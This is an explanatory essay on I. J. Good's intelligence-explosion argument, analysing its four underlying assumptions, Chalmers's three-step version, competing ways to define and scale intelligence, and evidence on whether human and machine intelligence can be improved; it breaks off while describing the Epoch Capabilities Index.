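# The four assumptions behind the intelligence explosion

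## Good's argument and its four assumptions

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which machines repeatedly design more intelligent machines, ever faster, until they far exceed humans. The name comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. The idea is older. Muehlhauser's timeline of early writing on the subject, *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), traces Good's first description of the mechanism to 1959 and quotes Turing's 1951 remark that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers.

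Recursive self-improvement is the broader pattern in which AI systems improve AI systems, and each improvement helps to produce the next. It can run slowly or gradually stop, in which case no explosion follows. The singularity thesis is the claim that an intelligence explosion will happen and will break the continuity of human history. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, mostly uses "singularity" for the explosion itself, while David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, includes the break in history in the hypothesis he argues against. The difference matters because a reason to doubt that break need not be a reason to doubt that machines can improve machines.

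A machine can also become faster without becoming more intelligent, and Good's argument is about intelligence. Chalmers distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", as does Hutter (2012) in *Can Intelligence Explode?*. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that the designers are themselves programs running on the latest computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and 2 + 1 + ½ + … adds up to four years. Physical limits would stop the doubling long before speed became infinite. But even a complete speed explosion could leave the designers no more intelligent than they were at the start.

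### The argument step by step

Good's passage is three sentences long. He defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. He then observes that "the design of machines is one of these intellectual activities". It follows, he thinks, that such a machine could design better machines, that an explosion would "unquestionably" result, and that human intelligence would drop far behind. With the help of Chalmers's paraphrase, which fills in a step that Good leaves out, the reasoning comes to this:

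1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, a machine that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities. (Two assumptions enter here. *Attribution*: machines can properly be said to have intelligence. *Improvability*: intelligence is something a system can come to have more of.)
2. People will build such a machine. (*Surpassing*: a machine can have more intelligence than humans.)
3. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
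4. So the machine will be better than any human at designing machines.
5. Humans designed this machine, and it designs better than they do, so it can design a machine more intelligent than itself. (*Design capacity*: a machine that surpasses humans can do this.)
6. The new machine is in the same position, and so is each one after it. (*Improvability* again, since every step needs room above it.)
7. So intelligence rises from machine to machine, ever faster, and leaves human intelligence far behind.

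Step 4 rests entirely on Good's definition, which gives no support to step 2. A machine that beat people at everything except designing machines would not count as ultraintelligent under that definition. This protects the inference, but it also makes the claim that an ultraintelligent machine will exist bolder.

Step 5 does not follow by logic alone. A better designer produces a better machine only if a better machine is possible and within reach. Similarly, a climber stronger than the first party up Everest still gets no higher than the summit. Good also compares his machine with any one human, but the humans who build it may be a team of thousands, and a machine that outperforms each member does not necessarily outperform the team. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) use a higher standard for the endpoint of an explosion, which is systems whose capabilities far surpass those of "biological humanity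 as a whole". Applying that standard to the first designer would close the gap in step 5 but make step 2 harder to satisfy.

### Presuppositions and premises

An argument can fail because a premise is false or because a presupposition fails. A presupposition is something that must hold for the argument's sentences to have a clear meaning. For example, "Lead is lighter than cork" is false, as a pair of scales would show. "Tuesday is lighter than Wednesday" has no clear meaning because it presupposes that days have weight, and they don't.

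Chalmers acknowledges that Good's argument presupposes that intelligence exists and can be compared between systems. Otherwise, the notion of more-than-human AI "does not even make sense". For simplicity, he then assumes a measure that assigns an intelligence value to any system. Thorstad likewise thinks the natural reading of Good assumes an unambiguous concept of general intelligence that applies to machines. For the sake of argument, he grants this concept and the claim that machines may approach human intelligence, so that he can criticize only the claims about growth. He says earlier critics mostly either doubted the concept of general intelligence or its use here, or denied that machines would reach the human level any time soon.

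A new test result does not answer critics who think that intelligence is not one thing, and a sharper definition does not answer those who think that the machines will never be good enough. But each of the four assumptions is open to both kinds of criticism.

| Assumption | What has to make sense | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Improvability | "More intelligent than" puts at least some systems in order | Systems can in fact gain intelligence, with room left above the best so far |
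| Attribution | "Intelligent" applies to machines in a sense the argument can use | Some machine that people can build meets the conditions |
| Surpassing | One scale covers humans and machines | Some machine that people can build stands higher on it than humans |
| Design capacity | A "better" machine is a more intelligent one, and the design is the machine's own work | A machine that surpasses humans has the skill to design its own superior |

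Attribution is the most conceptual of the four assumptions, because two people can agree on every fact about what a machine does and still disagree about whether to call it intelligent. Design capacity is more empirical. Once "design" and "better" are defined, whether the assumption holds depends mostly on what machines turn out to be able to do.

The assumptions also depend on one another. Surpassing needs attribution, since a machine with no intelligence cannot have more of it than a person. It also needs a common scale, and improvability does not supply one. People might grow more intelligent by human standards, and machines by machine standards, with no way to compare across the two. (What sort of scale would do is a question in its own right.)

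The machine needs to surpass humans in only one respect, designing machines. A machine that wrote worse poetry than a child could still start the process if it designed machines better than the best human designers. Chalmers argues that even a system far below the human level overall could in principle reach and then surpass that level, if it could improve itself or design improved successors. He adds that humanity is the clearest example of a system with this capacity, and that less intelligent examples are not obvious. The successors of such a system would still have to surpass human designers at some point, or they would never be better than what people could have built without them.

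Because of this order, some objections undermine more assumptions than others. If attribution fails, surpassing and design capacity also fail, at least as stated above. The other three assumptions can all be true even if design capacity fails, in which case there may be machines far more intelligent than people but no explosion.

### Chalmers's three steps

Good goes from ordinary computers to ultraintelligence in one step and forecasts the arrival of the first ultraintelligent machine. Chalmers takes three steps. He calls a system AI if it is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ if it is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His equivalence premise is that there will be AI, his extension premise is that if there is AI there will be AI+, and his amplification premise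 is that if there is AI+ there will be AI++. Together they imply that there will be AI++.

Each premise has a time limit and holds only "absent defeaters". AI arrives "before long", which Chalmers takes to mean within centuries, and each later stage arrives "soon after", within decades. A defeater is anything, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest, or a deliberate ban, that keeps intelligent systems from exercising a capacity they have to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers avoids defining it as anything at all that would prevent a singularity, because the conclusion would then be close to trivial.

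He gives two arguments for the equivalence premise. The first is that it may become possible to simulate a human brain closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and the second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. For the extension premise, he argues that people will make AI, directly or eventually, by a method they can easily improve, as they can almost any program, and that improving the method will produce AI+.

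Good's own reasoning supports only the amplification premise. In Chalmers's version, let AI₁ be the first AI+, let AI₀ be its creator (human or artificial), and let δ be the difference in intelligence between them. Suppose that, absent defeaters, every system AIₙ creates an AIₙ₊₁ that is more intelligent by at least δ. By induction, the chain of systems has no last member, and enough steps of size δ add up to AI++. Each step relies on a "proportionality thesis" that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers considers this the most crucial assumption in the argument.

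All four of Good's assumptions reappear in this version. Improvability is assumed in the measure of intelligence and the supply of further steps of size δ, attribution in the equivalence premise, surpassing in the extension premise, and design capacity in the amplification premise. The longer form lets doubters identify the first premise they question. For example, someone may accept human-level AI, and even AI+, but see no reason to expect the chain of further steps.

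### Other ways of drawing up the list

The assumptions can also be divided into a number other than four. In *Conceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Singularity* (2018), the AI researchers Pei Wang, Kai Liu and Quinn Dougherty break the belief that AI will lead to a singularity into three statements. The first is that a real number can measure a system's intelligence. The second is that AI should be able to raise its own intelligence, by learning or by recursive self-improvement. The third is that once AI passes the human level, its entire future will look like a single point to people, because they won't be able to comprehend it.

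Saying that one intelligence surpasses another requires a common scale, and measuring intelligence by a real number is a stricter version of that requirement. The statement that AI can raise its own intelligence combines two assumptions, improvability and design capacity. The list omits attribution, which is unsurprising because the researchers are building a reasoning system that they regard as a step towards general intelligence.

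Unlike the other assumptions, the statement about comprehension describes how an explosion would look to human onlookers, not what would cause one. None of the seven steps above has a premise about what people can understand. People can also fail to understand machines without an explosion. Müller (2020) notes in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that machine-learning systems are typically opaque even to experts. A machine could also outperform people and remain understandable. Wang, Liu and Dougherty themselves describe a machine whose problem-solving score climbs steadily with no upper bound, far past any human score, but which people would still understand in principle because its designers had fixed the way it learns. They reject the singularity because they doubt that anyone can build a machine whose ability to learn also grows exponentially.

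Good's passage also includes consequences. He ends it by calling the ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge quotes this in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), along with Good's forecast that such a machine would more probably than not exist before the end of the twentieth century. Vinge comments that Good captured the essence of the runaway but did not pursue its most disturbing consequences. The forecast was wrong, and such a machine may not be docile, but the argument from step 1 to step 7 does not assume either the date or docility.

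Other lists emphasize different assumptions. Thorstad, following an earlier collection of essays on the singularity, gives a singularity hypothesis three components: a quantity, accelerating growth in that quantity, and a resulting discontinuity in human history. The word "quantity" covers most of what Good assumes about intelligence, and growth is listed separately. Müller suspects two prominent advocates, Ray Kurzweil and Nick Bostrom, of assuming that intelligence has a single dimension and that intelligent agents form a mathematically well-ordered set, and he complains that neither discusses intelligence at any length. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, who think an explosion very likely, give only "one clear prerequisite" in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, which concerns the kind of system that could start it.

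To some extent, authors list an assumption separately because they mean to dispute it. Four is a convenient count for Good's own passage because, in the order improvability, attribution, surpassing, and design capacity, each assumption can fail while the ones before it hold. The "ever faster" in step 7 rests on a further claim, the growth premise, about how large the gains are and how soon they come.

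### What to ask of each assumption

Each of the four assumptions raises the questions of what exactly it means, whether it is true, and whether a weaker version would be enough for the argument. The last question is easy to neglect, but it often determines how much an objection matters, because critics tend to attack the strongest form of a claim, which the argument may not need.

John Searle and Ned Block have argued that even a perfect emulation of a human brain might have no mind and no real intelligence. Chalmers thinks they are wrong, but his argument does not depend on this, because he stipulates that intelligence here is only a matter of behaviour and behavioural dispositions. He points out that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious or truly intelligent.

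Chalmers is also willing to drop the word "intelligence". The argument then requires only some capacity that people can build machines to have in greater measure than they do, and that grows with the ability to create systems that have it. His main candidate is programming ability. Showing that there is no single thing called intelligence would not refute this version, but the version also establishes less. People care about an explosion because of what might increase with it, such as the capacity to do science, make weapons or act wisely. An explosion in programming ability would increase those capacities only to the extent that they are correlated with it. Chalmers finds such a correlation more plausible for science than for happiness, and considers neither question trivial.

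## What kind of quantity intelligence would have to be

Good's argument compares intelligences in several ways. Saying that a machine is more intelligent than any human requires only a ranking. "Far more intelligent" also requires distances between ranks, and "ever faster" requires comparing the gains of one period with those of the next. Which of these comparisons make sense depends partly on what intelligence is, and researchers don't agree on that. *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space* (Rosenbloom, 2023) mentions a list of 71 definitions and concludes that existing definitions do not all concern the same thing. Four conceptions in particular lead to different answers about which comparisons make sense.

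### The general factor in human test scores

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarize the correlations among test scores with a single statistic called the general factor, or g. Chalmers notes that many researchers place g at the core of cognitive ability, while others, such as Cosma Shalizi, consider it a statistical artefact.

An IQ score gives a person's position in a group. Test designers fit the raw scores to a bell curve with a mean of 100 and, in the United States, usually a standard deviation of 15, so about 2% of the group scores above 130. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) argues that this kind of measure is unsuitable for machines, because some machines may outperform others by many orders of magnitude and the comparison group would change with every advance in technology. If every machine in the group improved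 equally, the average would still be 100, and the scores would not show that an intelligence explosion had happened.

The correlations behind g also come from testing people, and they need not hold for machines. A pocket calculator beats everyone at arithmetic but can do nothing else, so its arithmetic score doesn't predict its other abilities. Legg and Hutter similarly argue that a collection of separate programs for shape patterns, number sequences and verbal analogies might earn a respectable score on a whole IQ test but be nearly useless for anything else.

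### Legg and Hutter's universal measure

Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that applies to any system and needs no comparison group. Informally, they define intelligence as an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that receives observations and rewards from an environment and responds with actions. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses the number of heads, winning both coins if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one. A more intelligent agent would also notice if the coins were biased and change its guess.

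The formal version is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

where

- π is the agent, understood as a rule that picks an action after any history of observations, rewards and actions;
- μ is an environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1;
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, a number between 0 and 1;
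- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen universal computer, the reference machine;
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with each extra bit of complexity;
- Υ(π), the total, is the agent's universal intelligence.

An environment with a 3-bit description has a weight of 1/8, and one with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024. A specialist that earns the full reward in the complex environment and nothing in the simple one scores about 0.001 in total. An all-rounder that earns half the reward in each scores about 0.063. For this reason Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a very simple program that tracks which actions have earned the most reward and usually repeats the best one.

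The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives these four numbers for k = 1 to 4, but its next value is 58. Legg and Hutter count the preference for 10 as part of intelligence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, while an agent's score depends almost entirely on the few simpler ones.

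The measure also cannot be computed exactly. Proving that a description is the shortest would require ruling out every shorter program, including those that keep running with no sign of whether they will ever stop. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call it "only asymptotically computable", and say that building a practical test from it is therefore not straightforward. This does little harm to Good's argument, because a quantity can exist even if no one can measure it exactly. Legg and Hutter compare it to randomness. Statisticians can check a sequence for only finitely many patterns, and a sequence with a hidden pattern may pass every check, but that is no reason to define "random" as "passes our checks". Similarly, a tester could estimate Υ by running an agent in a sample of randomly generated environments.

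The choice of reference machine is a bigger problem because it can reverse a ranking of agents. Switching machines changes any complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, which hardly matters for a very long string but can matter a lot for a simple environment. Suppose agent A expects a reward of 0.8 in environment X and 0.2 in environment Y, and agent B expects the opposite. On one reference machine, X takes 2 bits to describe and Y takes 4. Counting only these two environments, A scores 0.8/4 + 0.2/16 = 0.2125 and B scores 0.2/4 + 0.8/16 = 0.1. On another machine, X takes 4 bits and Y takes 2, so A scores 0.1 and B scores 0.2125.

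Legg and Hutter acknowledged this problem in 2007. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines if the reference machine was simple, but said that nobody had found an elegant solution. But *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that intelligence in this sense is "entirely subjective", because it depends on the reference machine. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) therefore treats the measure as relative to a prior, meaning a choice of weights, and defines the most intelligent agent as the best possible agent for that prior.

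### Intelligence as learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks, taking into account its prior knowledge, its experience, and how much the tasks require it to generalize. Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge and end up playing a game equally well. If one needed a hundred practice games and the other needed a million, the first is more intelligent by this definition.

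Legg and Hutter leave efficiency in the use of computing resources out of their definition. They say that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. They disagree with Chollet less than this suggests, because the efficiency he measures is mainly in learning from experience, and an agent that learns quickly from its data also scores higher on their measure, Υ.

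In *Conceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Singularity*, Wang, Liu and Dougherty separate learning from performance. They let S(t) stand for a system's total problem-solving capability at time t and propose to measure its intelligence by S′(t), the rate at which S increases. They use this measure to distinguish four types of system.

| Type | Problem-solving capability S(t) | Learning rate S′(t) | Examples |
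|---|---|---|---|
| B | Constant | Zero | Traditional computing |
| P | Rises towards a ceiling | Positive, but falls towards zero | Most machine-learning algorithms |
| G | Rises without limit | A positive constant | Many projects on general AI, including their own |
| R | Rises exponentially | Rises exponentially | None, and they doubt that anyone can build one |

Any of the four can be the best problem-solver at a given moment, depending on where each one starts. In learning, the order is basically B, P, G, R. Wang, Liu and Dougherty connect their proposal with IQ, which was originally a quotient. A ten-year-old who performed like a normal twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120, so the score partly reflected how fast the child had learned. Modern tests no longer calculate it this way. They don't extend this reasoning to machines because machines, unlike people, may not start with roughly similar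 abilities.

Measuring intelligence by S′ has some odd consequences. A G-type machine can keep acquiring skills forever without becoming any more intelligent. A P-type machine becomes less intelligent the more it learns, so an expert with almost nothing left to learn would have almost no intelligence.

Good's argument relies mainly on S, because it depends on what a machine can do when it designs another. A machine that never learned anything after it was built could still design a successor with greater fixed abilities, and the successor could do the same. These machines would all have zero intelligence as measured by S′, but they would still surpass human designers. Doubts about R-type systems, which concern a single system that improves its own learning, therefore don't rule out a sequence of different systems, each designing the next.

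### Ordinal and ratio scales

Geologists rank minerals by which one scratches which. On the usual scale talc has a hardness of 1 and diamond has 10, but this does not mean that diamond is ten times as hard. Any other numbers in the same order would record the same facts. A scale like this, which only ranks things, is called an ordinal scale. Mass has a ratio scale, on which zero means no mass at all and 10 kilograms is twice 5 kilograms, a ratio that stays the same in any units. Celsius temperature has an interval scale, which is between the two. The step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10.

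Suppose that four machines, each designed by the one before, score 10, 20, 40 and 80 on some test. The gains grow from 10 to 20 to 40, so progress seems to be accelerating. On a logarithmic scale the same machines might score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and progress would be steady. On a third scale they might score 40, 60, 70 and 75, and progress would be slowing. All three scales put the machines in the same order. If intelligence can only be ranked, it is meaningless to say that its growth is accelerating, because the acceleration comes from the choice of scale. One could still say that new machines were arriving more often, because lengths of time can be compared, but not that each machine brought a larger gain.

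Chalmers accepts that almost any measure on which his argument works can be rescaled into one on which it fails, so he restricts the argument to measures that fit people's intuitive sense of intelligence. This restriction helps less than it might. People have firm intuitions about which of two colleagues is cleverer, and some about large gaps, such as the one between a person and a mouse. But few have any intuition about whether one colleague is 10% cleverer than another, and Chalmers uses such percentages to discuss whether gains shrink from one generation to the next.

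Hutter uses chess to show that rescaling a measure of intelligence can make steady progress look like an explosion. Suppose perfect play counts as an intelligence of 1, and the best program at time t, between 0 and 1, has an intelligence of t. The score then rises steadily to its maximum of 1. If each score I is replaced with 1/(1 − I), the new score is 10 at time 0.9 and 100 at time 0.99, and it goes to infinity as t approaches 1, although the programs play exactly the same games. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible and doubts that a real explosion would accompany the infinite score.

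The same ambiguity appears in an exchange that the writer Kevin Kelly reported in a 2017 essay for the online magazine Backchannel. Kelly had asked Ray Kurzweil for evidence that AI was improving exponentially. Kurzweil replied that AI advances by levels in a hierarchy, that each new level takes exponentially more complexity, and that levels therefore arrive at a steady rate. Kelly took this as nearly the opposite of an explosion. But how big a step each level is depends on what a system can do with it, which a count of levels does not measure.

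Chess ratings suggest one way to measure intelligence that gives more than a ranking. They are based on players' results against each other, and a 200-point gap means the stronger player can expect to score about 75%, whether the two are club players or grandmasters. Differences between ratings are therefore meaningful, although the zero point is arbitrary. Legg and Hutter describe a proposal to rate AI systems this way over a broad range of tasks. They consider it incomplete because someone must first decide which tasks to include and how much weight to give each one.

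### The objection that intelligence has many dimensions

Kelly thinks there is no right way to make that decision. He regards intelligence as a combination of many types of cognition, each on its own continuum, and calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept. He asks readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, among them an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla, and says there is no scientific evidence for such a ranking. A squirrel can remember where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but in other respects its mind is much less capable than ours.

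Suppose one system scores 9 on one ability and 3 on another, and a second system scores 4 and 7. The first system wins by 12 to 11 if the abilities count equally, but the second wins by 18 to 15 if the second ability counts double. Unless there is a reason to prefer one set of weights, neither system has to be more intelligent than the other.

Legg and Hutter's measure is a weighted sum of this kind, taken over infinitely many environments instead of two abilities. The weights depend on the choice of reference machine, which is the many-dimensions objection in mathematical form.

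The objection also applies to chains of machines. If "better" means only "better in some respect", a system that scores (9, 3) on two abilities could design one that scores (4, 7), which is better at the second ability. That one could design a system that scores (9, 3), which is better at the first. Every machine would be better than its designer in some respect, but the chain would just alternate between the same two pairs of scores. An explosion therefore needs the same standard of "better" at every step.

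But some comparisons don't require weights. A system that scores (10, 8) is ahead of both of the others however much each ability counts. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine by this kind of comparison, across all intellectual activities, so his definition makes sense even if intelligence has a thousand dimensions. Kelly also predicts that no single machine will do everything better than people do. This may be true, but it is a claim about which machines are possible, and it makes sense only if we can say what doing "everything better" means.

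But the list of activities must be limited. Leike and Hutter show that if one counts every environment a computer can describe, every agent is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere. This is because some environment rewards even the most foolish behaviour. So a machine can be ahead on everything only if the list leaves such environments out, and a list of human intellectual activities is a reasonable choice.

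Good's argument requires only that the machines in the chain be comparable in intelligence with one another and with human designers. It doesn't depend on whether an octopus is more intelligent than a parrot. Müller thinks the argument's advocates make the stronger assumption that agents form a well-ordered set, in which any two members are comparable and every group of members has a lowest one.

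### Replacing intelligence with something else

Chalmers is willing to argue without the word "intelligence", which also helps against the many-dimensions objection. He replaces intelligence with a self-amplifying capacity, G. His argument requires that humans can create a system with more G than they have, and that from then on, any increase in a system's G brings at least a proportional increase in the G of the systems it can create. For example, if one machine has 10% more G than another, the best machine it can create must have at least 10% more G than the best the other can create. If the first machine humans create has δ times their G, each generation multiplies G by at least δ. When δ is 1.1, G increases a hundredfold within 49 generations.

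People care more about a second capacity, H, such as some kind of scientific reasoning. H can follow G loosely, as long as for every level of H, some level of G guarantees it. Chalmers adds that this link need hold only within one type of system, and that G may instead correlate with the capacity to create systems that have H.

If G is a single ability, such as programming, nobody has to weigh it against other abilities. However, programming may itself have many dimensions, and even if it does not, the scale problem remains because the definition of self-amplification uses ratios. The machines satisfy the definition if they score 10, 20, 40 and 80, but not if the same machines score 1, 2, 3 and 4. In the second case, the second machine scores twice as high as the first, but the machine it creates scores only 1.5 times as high as the one the first machine creates (3 against 2).

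Rescaling can also help the argument. Given an endless chain of ever better machines, someone can always choose numbers that double at each step, and Chalmers allows any numbers that preserve the order to count as a measure of the capacity (though he mentions that one might ask for more). Self-amplification is therefore easy to obtain by choosing a suitable scale. The link with H is harder to establish, at least where H has natural units, such as the number of theorems of a given kind that a machine can prove in a day, because renumbering G doesn't change that number.

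Another reply is to track something measurable that stands in for intelligence, such as research output. Suppose we count the new results a machine produces each year that other researchers confirm. This count has a true zero, and 40 results are twice as many as 20, so acceleration has a clear meaning. But the count also depends on the number and speed of the computers, and doubling either might double the output with no change in the program. Results also differ in importance, so counting them equally would rank a hundred minor lemmas above the theory of relativity. Giving them different values brings back the problem of weights.

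Research output could rise while intelligence stays the same, and it could also stall while intelligence rises. Kelly points out that experiments on living cells take time that thinking can't shorten, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

These weaknesses matter less to someone who cares mainly about the consequences. An explosion in research output would change the world whether it came from cleverer machines or just more machines. But it would support Good's claim about intelligence only if there were separate evidence that the machines had become better designers.

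### What each assumption needs

| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Attribution | A standard for counting as intelligent, with no comparison between systems |
| Improvability | An order, with the same standard of "better" at every step |
| Surpassing | An order that covers humans and machines |
| Design capacity | An order that covers a machine and the machine it designs |
| Growth premise | Gains of comparable size, and so at least an interval scale |
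| Proportionality thesis | A ratio scale |

The four assumptions require at most a ranking of systems by intelligence, and that ranking can leave many pairs of systems unranked. It can be based on a single ability, such as machine design, as long as "more intelligent" means "better at that ability" throughout.

More ambitious claims require a stronger scale. Chalmers's definition of AI++ requires an interval scale because it compares two gaps, one of them between a human and a mouse. Thorstad states the singularity hypothesis as the claim that self-improving agents will quickly become "orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human", which requires a ratio scale. Good's "far surpass" is vaguer, but it also requires more than a ranking.

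An argument that intelligence has no natural unit therefore counts against the growth premise but not against the four assumptions. Defending the growth premise requires naming a quantity, such as programming ability or research output, and justifying measuring it on one scale rather than another.

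## Whether intelligence can be improved, and how far

The assumption that intelligence can be improved requires only that one system can be more intelligent than another and that the best system so far can be surpassed. The evidence comes from human test scores and from the benchmarks researchers use to compare AI models. How relevant each is to Good's argument depends on which of three different changes "improve" refers to.

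### Three senses of improvement

A system can learn more while its abilities stay the same. A medical student who memorizes the bones of the hand knows more, but her memory works no better than before. A system can also get better at learning, so that the next subject takes less time. Or a better-designed successor can replace a system that hasn't itself improved, as a faster car replaces an older model.

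In *Conceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Singularity*, Wang, Liu and Dougherty distinguish gaining specific beliefs and skills, which they place at the object level, from improving the procedures for acquiring them, which they place at the meta level. In people, the meta level is mostly innate. A person can adjust it only slowly and within limits, and larger changes come from evolution, where a bad change usually kills the individual that has it. They also warn against treating a program that rewrites its own code as self-improving. Programs in languages such as Lisp have been able to do this for many years without any dramatic result, and a program can get the same effect by changing its data.

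Replacement changes the parts of a system that learning leaves fixed, which Rosenbloom calls the system's architecture. In his account, one AI system can create another either by building a new system or by modifying its own architecture. For software the difference is small, since a program that rewrites its fixed parts produces the same result as one that writes a successor with the same new parts.

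In Good's argument the machine designs a better successor, so it does not have to improve itself. Learning matters only indirectly, because a designer who knows more may design better. Today's engineers build far better computers than Good's colleagues did, and few people would credit this to better brains. Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, make a similar distinction. By intelligence they mean what an individual's own mind can do, while their broader term "techne" also covers what people can work out with the help of things like tools. In their view human intelligence has not changed much, which would mean that people got from the abacus to the microchip almost entirely by learning more.

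### The rise and fall of human test scores

Scores on intelligence tests rose through most of the twentieth century. The rise is easy to miss because publishers reset the average to 100 whenever they revise a test, but it shows up when successive generations take the same version. Psychologists call it the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it in more than a dozen countries. *One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) pooled 271 samples from 31 countries, covering almost four million people tested between 1909 and 2013. Scores rose by an average of 0.28 IQ points a year, or about 29 points over the whole period. The gains were larger on tests of reasoning with unfamiliar patterns (0.41 points a year) than on tests of acquired knowledge, such as vocabulary (0.21).

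In some countries, including Norway, Denmark and Finland, test scores have stopped rising and begun to fall. Norway tests most of its young men for military service. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg (2018) used the scores of more than 700,000 men born between 1962 and 1991 in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused*. Average scores rose until the men born around 1975 and then declined. The same pattern appears when brothers are compared with each other. Brothers have the same parents, so the decline can't simply be due to immigration or to less intelligent parents having more children. Something in the men's surroundings must have changed, although the comparison doesn't show what.

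Schooling is one of the few influences on intelligence that researchers have managed to isolate. People who stay in school longer score higher on intelligence tests, but this could be because higher scorers choose to stay. *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 142 estimates from 42 data sets with more than 600,000 participants, and included only studies that addressed this problem.

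| Study design | Gain per extra year of schooling |
|---|---|
| Compare people who had the same test score when young but then got different amounts of schooling | 1.2 IQ points |
| Compare people before and after a law made children stay in school longer | 2.1 IQ points |
| Compare children of nearly the same age who fall on either side of the cut-off date for starting school | 5.2 IQ points |

The cut-off studies test children soon after the extra year, so some of that large gain may fade. But Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found benefits that lasted into old age in the other studies, and they found gains in every broad category of ability they examined.

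Attempts to raise intelligence by mental exercise have mostly failed. Adrian Owen and colleagues (2010), in *Putting Brain Training to the Test*, had 11,430 adults practise online for six weeks. Some trained on reasoning and planning, others on memory, attention and similar skills, and a control group looked up answers to obscure questions. People got better at whatever they practised, but the improvement did not carry over to other tests, even closely related ones. Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme (2016) reviewed 87 publications on training working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it. Trainees improved on similar memory tasks, but when the comparison group had also done some kind of training, there was no convincing evidence of gains in reasoning, reading comprehension or arithmetic.

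These results show that a higher test score can be a poor sign of greater intelligence, but they don't prove that practice can never work. Owen's participants had to train for only ten minutes three times a week, so some did as little as three hours in all, while a school year takes hundreds of hours.

### Whether the gains are gains in general intelligence

The same doubt applies to the Flynn effect. If a gain of 29 points were a gain in intelligence as a whole, the average person of 1909 would have had an IQ of about 71 by the standards of 2013, close to the usual threshold for intellectual disability. Flynn found this absurd and thought people had instead become used to a particular way of thinking. Asked what dogs and rabbits have in common, a person in 1900 might have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits. The highest-scoring answer is that both are mammals. On the main American test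 for children, Flynn calculated that scores on questions of this type rose by about 24 points between 1947 and 2002, while scores on arithmetic rose by only about 2.

Jelte Wicherts and colleagues (2004) tested this suspicion statistically. If a rise in general ability explained the higher scores, people from different generations with the same general ability should do equally well on each part of a test. In five data sets, members of the later generation did better on some parts than their general ability predicted, so the gains were at least partly specific to those parts.

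Schooling might likewise improve a pupil's general ability, or it might improve vocabulary, arithmetic and pattern-finding separately. Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary (2015) compared these explanations using 1,091 Scottish people who took intelligence tests at 11 and again at about 70. In the model that best fitted the later scores, education improved particular skills directly, without raising general ability.

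People who improve at many useful skills, such as reasoning about hypothetical cases, reading and calculating, can do more, whether or not a single factor underlies the gains. Good's argument requires only that intelligence can be ranked, and the ranking need not rest on a general factor.

The human evidence is weak either way on whether intelligence can be improved, because it comes from people learning more, and perhaps learning better, with brains whose basic design did not change. Nobody has tested a redesigned human. If brain training fails because the adult brain can't alter its own architecture, that limit does not apply to an engineer who can start again with a different architecture.

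### The Epoch Capabilities Index

AI developers often replace their models, but progress is hard to measure because models soon score close to 100% on any given test, and after that the scores no longer show which model is better. The tests researchers were using in 2026 were largely different from the ones they were using in 2023.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to solve this problem by combining many benchmarks into one scale of general capability. The research institute Epoch AI began with nearly 40 benchmarks, according to its *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. The method resembles item response theory, which psychologists use to compare people who have answered different questions. It estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty together. A model is rated highly capable if it does well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark is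 rated highly difficult if capable models do badly on it. Although these estimates depend on each other, the actual scores constrain them, because only some combinations of capabilities and difficulties fit those scores.

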